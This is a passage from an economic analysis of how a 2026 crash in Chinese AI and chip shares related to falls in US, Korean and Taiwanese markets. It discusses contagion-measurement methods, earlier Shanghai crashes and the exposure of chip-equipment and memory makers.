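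Chinese shares, by contrast, kept falling. The CSI 300 had fallen for ten weeks in a row by mid-October, according to China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026), and the streak eventually reached twelve weeks. It must have begun in August, soon after the Nasdaq 100 started to recover.

If losses in Shanghai were enough to pull down AI shares elsewhere, some sign of it should have appeared in those weeks, but none did in the main indexes. Good news from American companies could have hidden a weak effect. Investors may also ignore bad news from abroad until they are nervous about their own market, in which case the Chinese crash would have begun to matter only in October. That explanation is hard to refute because it fits both a calm September and a turbulent November, but it requires something other than China to have made investors nervous first.

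In October, investors were nervous about whether companies could keep borrowing to build data centres at higher interest rates. *Black Thursday* (Lee, 2026) reported that the Kospi fell 7.57% on 15 October after American inflation came in higher than expected and bond yields rose. Foreign investors sold 3.6 trillion won of Korean shares that day. In China, the CSI 300 lost 2.37% between 13 October and the following Monday. China Economic Review attributed the selling of technology shares there to a "global retreat" from AI investments, so in its account the trouble came from outside China.

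On Friday 30 October, shares fell in Shanghai hours before they fell in New York, but both markets may have been reacting to the same news from Intel. The company forecast fourth-quarter sales of US$15 billion to US$16 billion, less than the US$16.5 billion it had just reported, and its shares fell 28.6% in New York. The Philadelphia chip index lost 7.2% and ended October down 15.4%. In Shanghai, the STAR50 had already closed at about 1,161, some 5% below its low of the day before. Large American companies usually publish their results after the New York close. If Intel did so on Thursday evening, traders in Shanghai had the news when they started work on Friday and could act on it before New York reopened.

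### 5 November on Wall Street

Americans voted in midterm elections on Tuesday 3 November, and the Democrats won in Congress and in many governors' races. Most shares rose on Wednesday, and the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, had its best day in three months. But companies that supply data centres did badly. Nvidia fell 3.2%, according to AP's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), while the hyperscalers held up.

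On Thursday the selling became widespread. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, its largest fall since President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, leaving it nearly 12% below its October record. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Kageyama, 2026, *Asian benchmarks decline after AI worries send Wall Street tumbling*). The Philadelphia chip index dropped 12%, its worst day since the pandemic crash of 2020.

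*Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the selling to fear that Democrats would scrutinise AI more closely and delay data-centre construction. Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading pointed to the governorships in particular. Many voters in both parties object to data centres, mainly because the centres raise electricity bills, and newly elected politicians could order pauses in construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that such pauses might put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. Building fewer data centres would reduce demand for chips, cooling equipment and power.

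The pattern of losses fits this explanation fairly well. Companies that supply or build data centres fell the most. The chipmakers Advanced Micro Devices and Nvidia lost 17% and 9%. The data-centre operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each lost more than 14%, and GE Vernova, an American maker of power equipment, lost 7.4%. Amazon and Alphabet, which pay for data centres, fell only 2.2%. Fear spreading from China might also have hit chip shares hardest, because the Chinese crash was in hardware, but it would not explain why GE Vernova fell three times as far as Amazon.

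Chinese shares had a strong session on Thursday, which ended hours before New York opened, according to International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026). Investors in Hong Kong were selling AI hardware shares and buying Chinese internet platforms, so mainland chip shares may have missed out on the gains. But there was no crash in Shanghai that could have spread to New York that day.

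The election cannot be the whole explanation either. By Reuters's count, 5 November was the fifth time since mid-October that the Nasdaq Composite had fallen by more than 500 points in a day. Investors had been worrying since late summer about "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. Shares in both had lost at least half their value in the month since the Nasdaq's record. Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years now cost a record 12.7% of the sum insured per year. Higher interest rates had made these companies fragile, and the election result threatened the rapid construction their lenders were counting on.

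The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost US$2.5 trillion in value on 5 November, about five times the US$480 billion that the STAR50's companies had lost in almost four months. If that US$480 billion was 40% of the STAR50's value, the whole index was worth about US$1.2 trillion at its peak, roughly half of the Nasdaq 100's one-day loss.

### 6 November in Asia

South Korea's Kospi index had already fallen 5.3% on Thursday, after investors sold data-centre shares in New York on Wednesday. On Friday it fell more than 8% soon after opening, a drop that stops all trading for 20 minutes under the exchange's rules, according to AsiaOne's *Asia stocks crumble after AI rout rocks US markets* (2026). The index dipped below 5,000 points for the first time since February, then recovered slightly. Taiwan's index, dominated by the chipmaker TSMC, lost more than 8% during the day, according to Sinkewicz's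 *Asian stock markets plunge* (2026).

| Index | Fall on 6 November |
|---|---|
| Taiwan's main index | more than 8% during trading |
| Kospi (South Korea) | almost 9% at worst, about 6% later |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | almost 6% at the close |
| STAR50 (Shanghai) | up to 5% during trading |
| Hang Seng AI index (Hong Kong) | 4% during trading |
| CSI 300 (mainland China) | 1.4% |
| Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | 1.3% |
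| Shanghai Composite | 1.1% |
| S&P/ASX 200 (Australia) | 0.5% |

Several reports noted how little the Chinese market lost, but most of the contrast with Korea and Taiwan comes from comparing unlike indexes. The Shanghai Composite holds many banks and industrial companies, whereas a few chipmakers dominate the Korean and Taiwanese indexes. The Australian index, which has hardly any technology shares, fell less than the Chinese ones. The STAR50 is a fairer comparison, and it fell by as much as 5% before partly recovering. Chinese AI shares therefore fell too, though probably less than Korean ones.

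Several things may have limited the effect on Chinese shares. The STAR50 had already fallen by nearly half, so it had less of its gains from the boom left to lose. Bargain hunters bought shares during the day, and International Business Times also credits Beijing's measures to support the market. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, still did not think China could "completely escape the fallout from Wall Street" when the selling was so aggressive.

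The Austrian news agency APA wrote in *Leitbörsen in Asien stark im Minus* (trend.at, 2026) that the wave of selling had spilled over from the United States into Asia. That is a good description in everyday language, but only part of the selling in Asia meets the stricter definition of spillover. SK Hynix sells memory chips for American data centres, so it would lose orders if a law delayed those data centres, even if no American share price moved. Korean investors who sold on Friday morning were reacting partly to Wall Street's losses and partly to the election result that Wall Street had also reacted to, which they could have read about on Wednesday. It would be just as hard to separate spillover from a shared cause if a fall seemed to spread from Asia to the United States.

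### Late November and December

The Nasdaq Composite lost about 10% in the week to 20 November, its worst week since March 2020. Anthropic's shares began trading in New York that Thursday after a record-breaking share sale, and by Friday morning they were falling too. Samsung lost 7% that day. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and major backer of OpenAI, lost 14.5%, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, was down almost 6%, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026).

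Analysts again attributed the fall mostly to American causes. Kathleen Brooks of the broker XTB cited high financing costs, excessive spending on AI and possible restrictive laws in the United States. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies said investors feared that Nvidia would stop financing the young cloud companies that buy its chips, but he saw no compelling evidence yet that the spending boom had peaked. Analysts also doubted whether Anthropic's revenue would grow fast enough to cover its spending commitments of US$900.9 billion.

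Chinese hardware shares had a similar week, with ChiNext down 8.8%. On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive less than two weeks earlier amid a scandal. Nvidia's shares jumped 31% and the Nasdaq Composite 6.5%, according to International Business Times' *Nasdaq Drops 1.8% as Nvidia Tumbles 5% and Chip Stocks Retreat* (2026). They lost part of that gain by Tuesday morning, when the index was down 1.8% and Nvidia about 5%. ChiNext and the Shanghai Composite did not recover with US shares and fell to their lowest points of the year on Thursday. They rebounded on 27 November because China's cabinet promised support.

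By then the Korean market had lost nearly half its value in five months. *AI trust crisis exposes cracks in Korea's stock market* (Choi, 2026) attributes the fall to doubts about the returns on AI investment. At the start of December the S&P 500 was also in a correction and had lost all its gains for the year, according to *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction* (Faridi, 2026).

### The causes that reporters named

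None of these reports blames the November falls on China. Reuters on 5 November and Dow Jones on 20 November (carried by Morningstar) discussed the causes at length without mentioning China. AP cited borrowing costs and the elections. Where the coverage of 6 November mentions Chinese shares, it attributes their fall to the American sell-off.

Jun's report on the Korean fall of 6 August comes closest to an exception, because the Korea Times included Chinese competition in semiconductors among its keywords. Competition from Chinese chipmakers could well hurt Samsung and SK Hynix, but it would do so whether Chinese share prices were rising or falling, so it isn't spillover from the crash.

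The reporters' silence about China is stronger evidence against a sudden shock from Shanghai than against a slower influence. Journalists who cover a market on the day of a crash ask traders what happened, and traders usually name the latest news. Reporters are unlikely to have missed a sudden shock, especially at Reuters, which had called the Chinese crash a bad omen only ten days before. They could easily have missed a slower influence, because a fund manager who had read about Chinese losses since July might have been a little quicker to sell in November and still have sincerely told a reporter that the election was the reason.

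## How can a spillover be told from a shock common to all markets?

A market can fall first because it is the most fragile, without causing any of the falls that follow. If American bond yields rise, AI shares everywhere lose value, and the quickest losses will probably come where shares trade at 100 times earnings and small investors have bought them with borrowed money. A later comparison of dates would show that falls in Shanghai predicted falls in New York, even though New York might have lost just as much if the Shanghai exchange had been shut all autumn. A market may also fall first because it is the first to open after the news, as Shanghai probably was after Intel's forecast at the end of October.

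Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, write the problem as a pair of equations. The price in each market depends on the price in the other, on shocks that hit both, and on news about that market alone. Because the two markets can affect each other at the same time and nobody can observe all the shared shocks, one would need an event that hit only Shanghai to measure its effect on New York.

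Such events are rare. The share sale of the memory-chip maker CXMT in July 2026 came close, because it had little effect on the profits of a company like Nvidia. But it coincided with the fear of higher American interest rates that Zhang reported, so economists cannot isolate a Chinese cause even in that fortnight. They therefore rely mostly on indirect tests, which use correlations, trading hours or forecast errors.

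### Why correlation rises in every crisis

Correlation measures how closely two series move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Forbes and Rigobon showed that it rises whenever one market becomes more volatile, even if the link between the two markets stays the same. The jump in correlation that usually accompanies a crash therefore doesn't by itself show that panic is spreading, though people often take it as a sign of that.

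Suppose an imaginary market B moves by half as much as another, A, plus some movement of its own, typically 1.33% a day. When A typically moves 1% a day, the correlation between them is 0.35. If A becomes more volatile and typically moves 2% a day, the correlation rises to 0.6. B still responds to A as it did before, but A's larger movements now account for a greater share of B's.

Forbes and Rigobon's correction removes this effect:

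adjusted correlation = r / √(1 + d(1 − r²))

Here r is the correlation measured during the crisis, and d is the proportional rise in the variance of the market where the shock began. Variance is the square of the typical movement, so when A's movement doubles, its variance quadruples, which is a rise of 300%, and d is 3. With r at 0.6, the sum under the root is 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.92, and the adjusted correlation is 0.6 / 1.71, or about 0.35, the same as in calm times. All these numbers are illustrative. To use the formula, one must already know where the shock began, which is part of the dispute over AI shares in 2026.

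The correction made a large difference to the results for the Hong Kong crash of October 1997. Forbes and Rigobon compared Hong Kong with 27 other markets, using the month after the crash and the 21 months before it. Without the correction, 15 markets became significantly more correlated with Hong Kong, but with it only Italy did. The correction lowered the average correlation in the crisis month from 0.53 to 0.32, compared with 0.22 in the calm period. Forbes and Rigobon also found almost no strengthening of links after the Wall Street crash of 1987 or the Mexican devaluation of 1994.

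However, one month of prices is little data. Even after the correction, France's correlation with Hong Kong rose from 0.25 before the crisis to 0.60 during it, and the test did not find this rise significant. Forbes and Rigobon showed that the evidence for stronger links was weak, not that the links stayed constant.

They also use "contagion" in a narrow sense, for links that become stronger in a crisis. If a crash spreads through ordinary links, such as trade, they call it interdependence. That is still spillover, because the second market would not have fallen if the first hadn't. So a finding of "no contagion" doesn't rule out a lot of spillover.

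The formula corrects only for volatility, which is a more serious limitation for 2026. It assumes that no unobserved shock hits both markets and that B does not influence A. Forbes and Rigobon expected violations of these assumptions to matter little in the crises they studied. Rigobon later warned, in a review for the Bank of England, *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, that feedback between markets and omitted common causes bias the usual measures by amounts that change over time.

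Common causes are hard to rule out in any long crisis. *International Equity Markets Interdependence* (Bua and Trecroci, 2017) found that persistent spells of high volatility in share markets always coincided with economic slowdowns. In 2026 there were at least two possible common causes outside the AI industry: government bond yields at multi-year highs and disruptions to energy supplies. The European Central Bank discussed both in its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026).

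### What trading hours can show

The Shanghai and New York exchanges are never open at the same time, so one can check whether a fall in Shanghai predicts a fall in the next New York session, and whether a fall in New York predicts one in the next Shanghai session. The same test would be much harder to run on Shanghai and Seoul because their trading hours overlap.

If Shanghai regularly fell before New York, spillover from China would be more plausible, but a careful test would still have to account for news that both markets could react to. Otherwise, Shanghai would look like the cause on days like that of Intel's forecast. The result also depends on how the New York session is measured. Traders who wake to news of a crash in Shanghai will act on it as soon as New York opens, so a measure that starts from the opening price misses most of their reaction. A measure that starts from the previous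 day's close includes it, but also includes the reaction to everything American companies announced overnight.

The Chinese crash is also too short for a precise answer. Shanghai and New York had fewer than 80 trading days in common from the end of June to late October. In a sample of that size, a correlation below about 0.22 is hard to distinguish from chance. A test using daily data could detect a strong link between the two markets' falls, but it could easily miss a weak or slow one.

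### How much of a forecast error comes from abroad

Diebold and Yilmaz (2008), in *Measuring Financial Asset Return and Volatility Spillovers*, proposed a measure of spillovers that can cover many markets at once. They forecast each market from the recent movements of all the markets in the sample, then estimate how much of the variance in each market's forecast errors came from surprises in each market. Surprises in American shares, for instance, accounted for 22.2% of the error variance in forecasting Mexican shares ten weeks ahead, but only 3.0% for Turkish shares.

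Adding up all the parts that come from other markets gives the spillover index. For two markets, A and B, it is:

spillover index = 100 × (B's error variance due to A + A's error variance due to B) / total error variance of A and B

Diebold and Yilmaz applied the index to 19 markets, including Hong Kong but not mainland China, between January 1992 and November 2007. It was 36% for returns (the percentage changes in share prices) and 40% for volatility. Over time, the returns index rose slowly, while the volatility index jumped in crises.

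The method works poorly when surprises arrive in two markets at the same time. Suppose markets A and B have equally large surprises with a correlation of 0.5, and neither market's past helps forecast the other. The researcher has to put one market first. With A first, the method attributes 25% of B's error variance to A and none of A's to B. With B first, it attributes 25% of A's to B and none of B's to A. The index is 12.5% in both cases.

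Diebold and Yilmaz tried 68 orders and found that their volatility index hardly changed. This supports their estimate of the total spillover, but not of its direction. If a rise in American bond yields hits A and B together, the method attributes the shared part of the damage to whichever market comes first in the order. Putting Shanghai first because it trades first each day would make China look more influential than it is.

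Newer methods have not removed this problem. *Two-Step Regularized HARX to Measure Volatility Spillovers in Multi-Dimensional Systems* (January 2026) estimated how volatility in American share indexes is related to volatility in other assets. It reports that oil prices became more volatile along with shares, but leaves open whether shares were the cause or both reacted to something else.

### Wake-up calls

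A crash can spread between markets that do almost no business with each other. Under the "wake-up call" hypothesis, a crisis in one place prompts investors to reassess risks they had ignored in similar assets elsewhere. *The Global Crisis and Equity Market Contagion* (Bekaert, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2014) traces the term to the economist Morris Goldstein, who used it in 1998 for the Asian financial crisis. After Thailand's currency collapsed in 1997, investors began to doubt the whole "Asian miracle" and reassessed Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia and other countries.

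An American fund manager who owns no Chinese shares might read in 2026 that Chinese chip designers have lost half their value and decide that her own AI shares are too expensive. If she sells, that counts as spillover. Ahnert and Bertsch, two central-bank economists, built a model of this behaviour in 2022. Their investors can pay to find out whether a crisis elsewhere has a cause that also threatens their own region. When the cost of finding out is within a certain range, they pay only after seeing a crisis. The crisis can spread even when they learn that their region is not exposed.

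Looking for such effects in prices requires an estimate of how far each share should have fallen anyway. Bekaert and colleagues made such estimates for 415 groups of shares, each covering one industry in one country, during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. They based them on each group's normal sensitivity to American shares, to financial companies worldwide and to its home market, and counted only movements beyond the estimates as contagion. Contagion from the United States and from global finance was small. But the groups' sensitivity to their home markets rose by 50% on average, and countries with large deficits, high unemployment or high political risk suffered most. Trade and banking ties explained little of the difference. This is roughly what one would expect if investors had begun to examine each country's weaknesses.

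A wake-up call from Shanghai should hit foreign AI companies with very high valuations and profits far in the future, since they most resemble the Chinese companies whose shares fell, whether or not they do business in China. Shares of established companies with large current profits should fall less. The selling should follow bad news from Shanghai, and media coverage of Chinese losses should increase at about the same time. Ahnert and Bertsch suggest using news and social media attention as evidence.

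The autumn losses of the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius fit part of this description, but higher interest rates could also explain them, because both companies have heavy debts. Comparing them with other companies would help separate the two explanations. Higher rates should also hurt indebted companies outside AI, while a wake-up call about AI valuations should also hurt expensive AI companies with little debt.

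### Estimates for Chinese and American technology shares

Most research has found that American share prices affect Chinese ones more than the reverse. *Asian Flu or Wall Street Virus?* (Ivaschenko, 2002), an International Monetary Fund working paper from before the AI boom, identified the United States as the major source of spillovers to Asian share markets in three periods of the preceding decade.

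*Cross-Market Risk Spillovers and Tail Dependence* (2025), a study from Ningbo University in China, covers the shares most similar to those that crashed in 2026. It compares the Philadelphia chip index with an index of Chinese electronics companies, and the Nasdaq Composite with the Shanghai Composite, from January 2005 to August 2024. Past movements in the American indexes helped predict the Chinese ones, but not the other way round.

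That result is less conclusive than it looks, because the study appears to match the two markets by calendar date. New York can react to Shanghai on the same date, but Shanghai can react to New York only on the next. The test treats same-date moves as simultaneous and counts only later ones as prediction, so it would miss a quick reaction in New York to news from Shanghai.

A shock common to both markets would show up in the correlation between their returns on the same date, which was low, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 for Chinese electronics and American chip shares. Given how much each index normally moved in a day, a 5% fall in the Chinese index went with a fall of only about 0.5% to 1.4% in the American one, even with shared news included. On 30 October 2026, the Philadelphia index lost 7.2% after the STAR50 had lost about 5%. Links as strong as those seen up to 2024 could account for no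 more than a fifth of the American loss.

Links between markets may be stronger in a crisis, and *Cross-Market Risk Spillovers and Tail Dependence* found some evidence of this. Correlations between the US and Chinese markets rose sharply in 2008 and again in the pandemic of 2020. Periods of extreme risk in the Nasdaq and the Shanghai Composite also tended to coincide, with a coefficient of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. But enormous common shocks hit both markets in 2008 and 2020, so the higher correlations in those years may not reflect spillover.

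In *A Bipartite Graph Approach to U.S.-China Cross-Market Return Forecasting*, Liu, Grith and colleagues (2026) got the timing right by using each market's latest finished session to forecast the other's next one. They studied the 500 largest companies in each country from 2014 to 2021. For every share, they searched the previous 250 trading days for foreign shares whose movements tended to come first, and fed these into ten forecasting models. They then calculated what an investor would have earned from the forecasts between 2016 and 2021.

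Forecasts of Chinese shares from American ones did well. Before trading costs, most of the models had a Sharpe ratio (average profit divided by its volatility, at a yearly rate) above 1, and some approached 2. The signal from American shares faded within days. Forecasts of American shares from Chinese ones did much worse.

The study is less informative about a general crash because Liu and colleagues subtracted a market fund's movement from each share's return. They also measured the forecast session from its opening price, which leaves out any reaction already reflected in that price. Links in both directions became more common between 2014 and 2021, so the Chinese influence on American shares may have grown since.

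Studies disagree on whether China mainly receives shocks. *Signal from Noise* (2025) cites Zhou, Zhang and Zhang (2012), who found that volatility in the Chinese market significantly raised volatility elsewhere. But *When AI Sneezes, Does Asia Catch a Cold?* found that American technology shares remained the main source of shocks to Asia-Pacific markets after AI agents arrived, and that Taiwan received the most.

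Nobody seems to have estimated the spillover from the 2026 crash itself. Liu and colleagues' data end almost five years before the crash, and the Ningbo study's data end almost two years before it. Shanghai's STAR board opened only in 2019. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) has data into July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3. World technology shares fell by 4.4% around that release, compared with 4.2% after DeepSeek's model in January 2025. But the paper studies reactions to new models, not to falls in Chinese shares, and it notes that company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also occurred around the Kimi release. Any estimate of spillover in July would have to separate it from the effects of these events.

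### 2007, 2015 and 2016

Three earlier falls in Shanghai were followed by falls in New York within hours.

| Date | Shanghai Composite | S&P 500, later that day | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2007 | −8.8% | −3.5% | Weak American factory orders; trouble with subprime mortgages |
| 24 August 2015 | −8.5% | −3.9% | China had devalued the yuan on 11 August |
| 7 January 2016 | about −7% | −2.4% | China guided the yuan lower; oil prices were falling |

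In 2007 foreigners owned very few A-shares, so losses in Shanghai can't have forced many of them to sell elsewhere. On the day Shanghai fell, Freddie Mac, a large buyer of American mortgages, announced that it would stop buying the riskiest subprime loans. Diebold and Yilmaz include March 2007 among the episodes in which volatility spread between markets, and describe it as the first sign of the subprime problem. Shanghai shares recovered within weeks and more than doubled by October, while the American mortgage market went on to collapse. The fall in Shanghai may have alerted investors to trouble that was already present in the American mortgage market.

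The Chinese crash of 2015 comes closer to an experiment. Between 12 June and 8 July, the Shanghai Composite lost about a third of its value as investors who had borrowed to buy shares were forced to sell, while the S&P 500 lost only about 2%. *Cross-Market Risk Spillovers and Tail Dependence* also attributes the crash to domestic causes, because estimated risk rose more sharply in the Chinese indexes than in the American ones.

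The S&P 500's 11% fall in six trading days came only in late August, after the devaluation. Unlike a fall in share prices, a cheaper yuan affects foreign companies by making Chinese exports more competitive and imports more expensive for Chinese buyers, which is one of the channels Forbes and Rigobon describe. Investors also took the devaluation as a sign that the government was worried about growth. The contrast between July and August suggests that the yuan and China's economy hurt foreign markets more than the fall in Chinese shares did.

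On the morning of January 7th 2016, China set a lower official rate for the yuan, and a new rule that stopped trading after a 7% fall closed its share market within half an hour. The S&P 500 lost 6% that week. Cheap oil and the first increase in American interest rates in almost ten years were also pushing shares down, so not all of that loss came from China.

The 2026 crash had different causes. The analysis in The Straits Times cited curbs on Chinese exports as well as high valuations and doubts about AI. Reporters did not blame the fall in chip shares on a devaluation of the yuan or weak consumer spending.

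Mining companies that sell to China have a large weight in the Australian market, so its moves offer a rough check on whether investors fear for China's economy. The market fell 4.1% on 24 August 2015, slightly more than the S&P 500, but only 0.5% on 6 November 2026, when Korean and Taiwanese shares plunged. Investors that day were evidently worried about AI, not about Chinese demand for iron ore. The 2026 Chinese crash came without a currency shock or a sudden fear for China's economy, the two channels that probably did most to carry earlier Chinese crashes abroad.

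## Which chipmakers and suppliers outside China were exposed?

Foreign makers of chip-manufacturing equipment were the most exposed to the Chinese crash, because Chinese chipmakers are among their largest customers and pay for new factories partly by selling shares. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron compete with China's main memory-chip maker and would benefit if it ran short of money. American cloud companies depend on Chinese optical transceivers, but a fall in the Chinese manufacturers' share prices does not stop deliveries.

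By mid-November there was little sign that the crash had reduced Chinese orders. Most of the problems that spread through these trade links in 2026 spread to China from abroad. In August, for example, the largest transceiver maker's shares fell by as much as 16% in a day after news of a possible American import ban.

### Nvidia and the size of Chinese demand

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned US$17 billion in China and Hong Kong, 13% of its revenue. The US and Chinese governments then closed much of that market. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, and the company took a charge of US$4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In September China's internet regulator reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying Nvidia chips, according to *China's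 Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion*. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, but Nvidia's sales in China still depended on what both governments would allow.

Chipmakers and suppliers outside China depended much less on the STAR50. The biggest Chinese buyers of AI chips are internet companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are not in the STAR50 and can pay for data centres out of their profits from shopping, games and advertising.

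Chinese spending on AI is also small by American standards. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, about US$56 billion at the exchange rate of mid-2026. Microsoft alone spent US$45.2 billion on capital investment in the quarter it reported in late October 2026, roughly three quarters of it on processors and other short-lived equipment (观察者网, 2026, *美国要禁中国光模块，微软先急了*). At that rate, Microsoft invests almost ten times as much in a year as Alibaba planned to. Halving Alibaba's plan would have saved less per year than Microsoft spends in three weeks.

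Alibaba may have since raised its plan, and other Chinese companies are building data centres too, but Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spend on a similar scale to Microsoft. A slump in Chinese AI investment would therefore remove a small part of world demand for AI chips and, because of the export rules, an even smaller part of the demand Nvidia can serve.

### From share prices to equipment orders

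China matters far more to the companies that make chip-manufacturing machines. Factories in China bought 42% of such equipment sold worldwide in 2024, or US$49.6 billion of US$117.1 billion, according to the industry association SEMI. The table uses the companies' annual accounts from before the 2026 boom.

| Company | Financial year ending | Share of revenue from China |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | March 2025 | about 40% |
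| ASML (Netherlands) | December 2024 | 36% |
| Lam Research (United States) | June 2025 | 34% |
| Applied Materials (United States) | October 2025 | 30% |
| Nvidia (United States) | January 2025 | 13% |

Some of these percentages had probably changed by the time of the crash. In October 2025, eight months before the STAR50 peaked, ASML warned that its Chinese sales would fall significantly in 2026 after two very strong years. A lower Chinese share in ASML's 2026 accounts would therefore not by itself be evidence of spillover.

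Lower share prices could reduce orders for chipmaking machines. A chipmaker that sells new shares to fund a factory gets less money for each one after a crash, and investors who have just lost money may not want any. If the chipmaker can't borrow the difference or get it from the state, it builds less and orders fewer machines. The equipment maker loses the revenue when it would have delivered those machines, often several quarters later.

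Chinese technology companies had probably begun to find it harder to raise money by late October. The Straits Times reported that the losses were likely to slow their fund-raising, and Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong expected the crash to "put a stop" to many planned listings. But many of the companies whose shares crashed do not buy chip-making machines. MetaX and Moore Threads only design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. If they run short of money, the machine makers ASML and Lam are affected only if those manufacturers expand more slowly as a result.

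The memory-chip maker CXMT does buy machines, but it raised its money before most of the fall. Its July IPO brought in about US$4 billion (Li, 2026, *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*), which it keeps whatever happens to its shares. The first day's trading valued the company at US$485 billion. At that price, raising another US$4 billion would have required issuing new shares worth about 0.8% of the company, or about 1.7% if the price halved. That would dilute existing shareholders more, but it is hardly a reason to cancel a factory. A smaller company that has not listed yet is in a much worse position, since it may not be able to sell shares at all.

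The state can also replace some of the missing money. In 2024 the Chinese government and state banks set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about twelve times what CXMT raised.

Lam Research, for example, had revenue of US$18.4 billion in the year to June 2025, of which 34%, or about US$6.3 billion, came from China. If all its Chinese customers cut their purchases by a fifth, Lam would lose about US$1.25 billion, or 6.8% of its revenue.

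A fifth is a large cut for the stock market alone to cause. If the crash instead stopped one share sale as big as CXMT's, and the company would have spent the whole US$4 billion on machines within a year, the lost spending would equal about 8% of what factories in China spent on equipment in 2024. An 8% fall in Lam's Chinese sales would reduce its total revenue by 2.7%. That estimate is probably too high, because chipmakers also spend money on buildings, research and Chinese-made machines. Some of Lam's Chinese revenue also comes from factories owned by Samsung and SK Hynix, which do not raise money in Shanghai.

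CXMT did not seem to have cut its expansion plans by mid-November. On 14 November EconoTimes reported in *China's Planned Fab Expansion May Weigh on DRAM Contract Prices* that the company was planning ten factories, with most of the new capacity due within two years. A company can keep its plans after the funding for them is gone, and the first sign of trouble would be a delayed order rather than an announcement. ASML's shares fell on 20 November, but analysts blamed that day's losses mostly on American causes, so the fall is not a sign of delayed orders.

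CXMT also faces export controls, which more money would not remove. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of advanced chip-making machines to China, and *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026) describes access to these machines as the bottleneck in the company's expansion. If CXMT already wants more machines than foreign governments will let it buy, it could lose some of its funds without ordering fewer machines.

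### CXMT and the price of memory

CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and servers. It was the world's fourth-largest supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of the market, according to China Daily's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron are larger.

CXMT's shares began trading on 27 July, ten days after the STAR50's first crash, and rose 466% to close at 49 yuan. Liu (2026), in *CXMT projected to further soar as it narrows gap with Samsung*, reported that this made CXMT the most valuable company listed on the mainland, worth slightly more than Intel. The Japanese bank Nomura thought the price could more than double, to 116 yuan. Yang (2026), in *CXMT listing fuels concerns over DRAM prices and global memory competition*, reported other estimates of CXMT's future value, ranging from US$160 billion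 (about a third of its value after the first day) to US$1.1 trillion.

CXMT's shares lost more than a quarter of their value over the month to late October. People who bought in the share sale could withstand a much larger fall than those who bought on the first day. They paid about 8.7 yuan a share, so the price would have to fall 82% from its first close before they lost money.

Nomura expected CXMT's monthly capacity to grow from 280,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) at the end of 2025 to 350,000 at the end of 2026 and 550,000 at the end of 2028. It expected the company's market share to reach about 18% by then. If its rivals' output stayed the same, CXMT would have to double its own to reach that share, which would add about a tenth to world supply. CXMT aims for 30% of the market by 2030.

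More supply normally lowers prices, and a DRAM maker's profits are very sensitive to prices because most of its costs are for factories it has already built. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if Samsung sells a chip for 100 won that costs 60 won to make, a 10% fall in the price cuts the profit by a quarter. A former president of Nanya, a Taiwanese DRAM maker, said CXMT's ten factories could push down contract prices if they succeed, EconoTimes reported. If fund manager Wang Zhuo is right that Chinese chipmakers will end up in a price war, all three of CXMT's bigger rivals would suffer. They would suffer least in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits next to AI chips, because CXMT is furthest behind there.

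A tenth more supply over two or three years does not have to cause a slump, though, if AI data centres need more memory than that. In July, forecasters expected DRAM contract prices to rise fastest in the fourth quarter and then keep rising more slowly, according to 김 (2026), in *[CXMT가 흔든 D램 패권] ④ 메모리 가격 4분기 정점론*. The expected slowdown was enough to worry shareholders of Samsung and SK Hynix, because the companies' high share prices depended on profits continuing to grow quickly.

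CXMT's success in raising money worried them. The boom in Chinese shares gave CXMT cheap funds for factories that will compete with Korean ones, so a lasting slump in those shares should help Samsung and SK Hynix, if it affects them at all. Any benefit is unlikely before 2027, because CXMT has already raised the money for its current expansion. Its ability to pay for growth from 350,000 to 550,000 wafers may depend more on the stock market, but also on its profits, the state and foreign export rules.

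This makes it hard to argue that the fall in CXMT's shares caused the fall in Korean memory shares. Samsung stood to gain if CXMT lost value and ran out of money, so investors would have had little reason to sell Samsung over that risk. A drop in expected memory prices is a better explanation because it would hurt both companies.

### Chinese transceivers in American data centres

A large data centre needs millions of optical transceivers to link its equipment. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) puts Chinese manufacturers' share of the market at about two thirds of all units. The research firm Cignal AI (2026) estimates that the largest of them, Zhongji Innolight, sold US$2.6 billion of optical components for data centres in the first quarter of 2026, or 34% of the world market. Eoptolink, also Chinese, came second with US$1.1 billion. The market had doubled in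 a year, and Innolight's share had risen from 25%.

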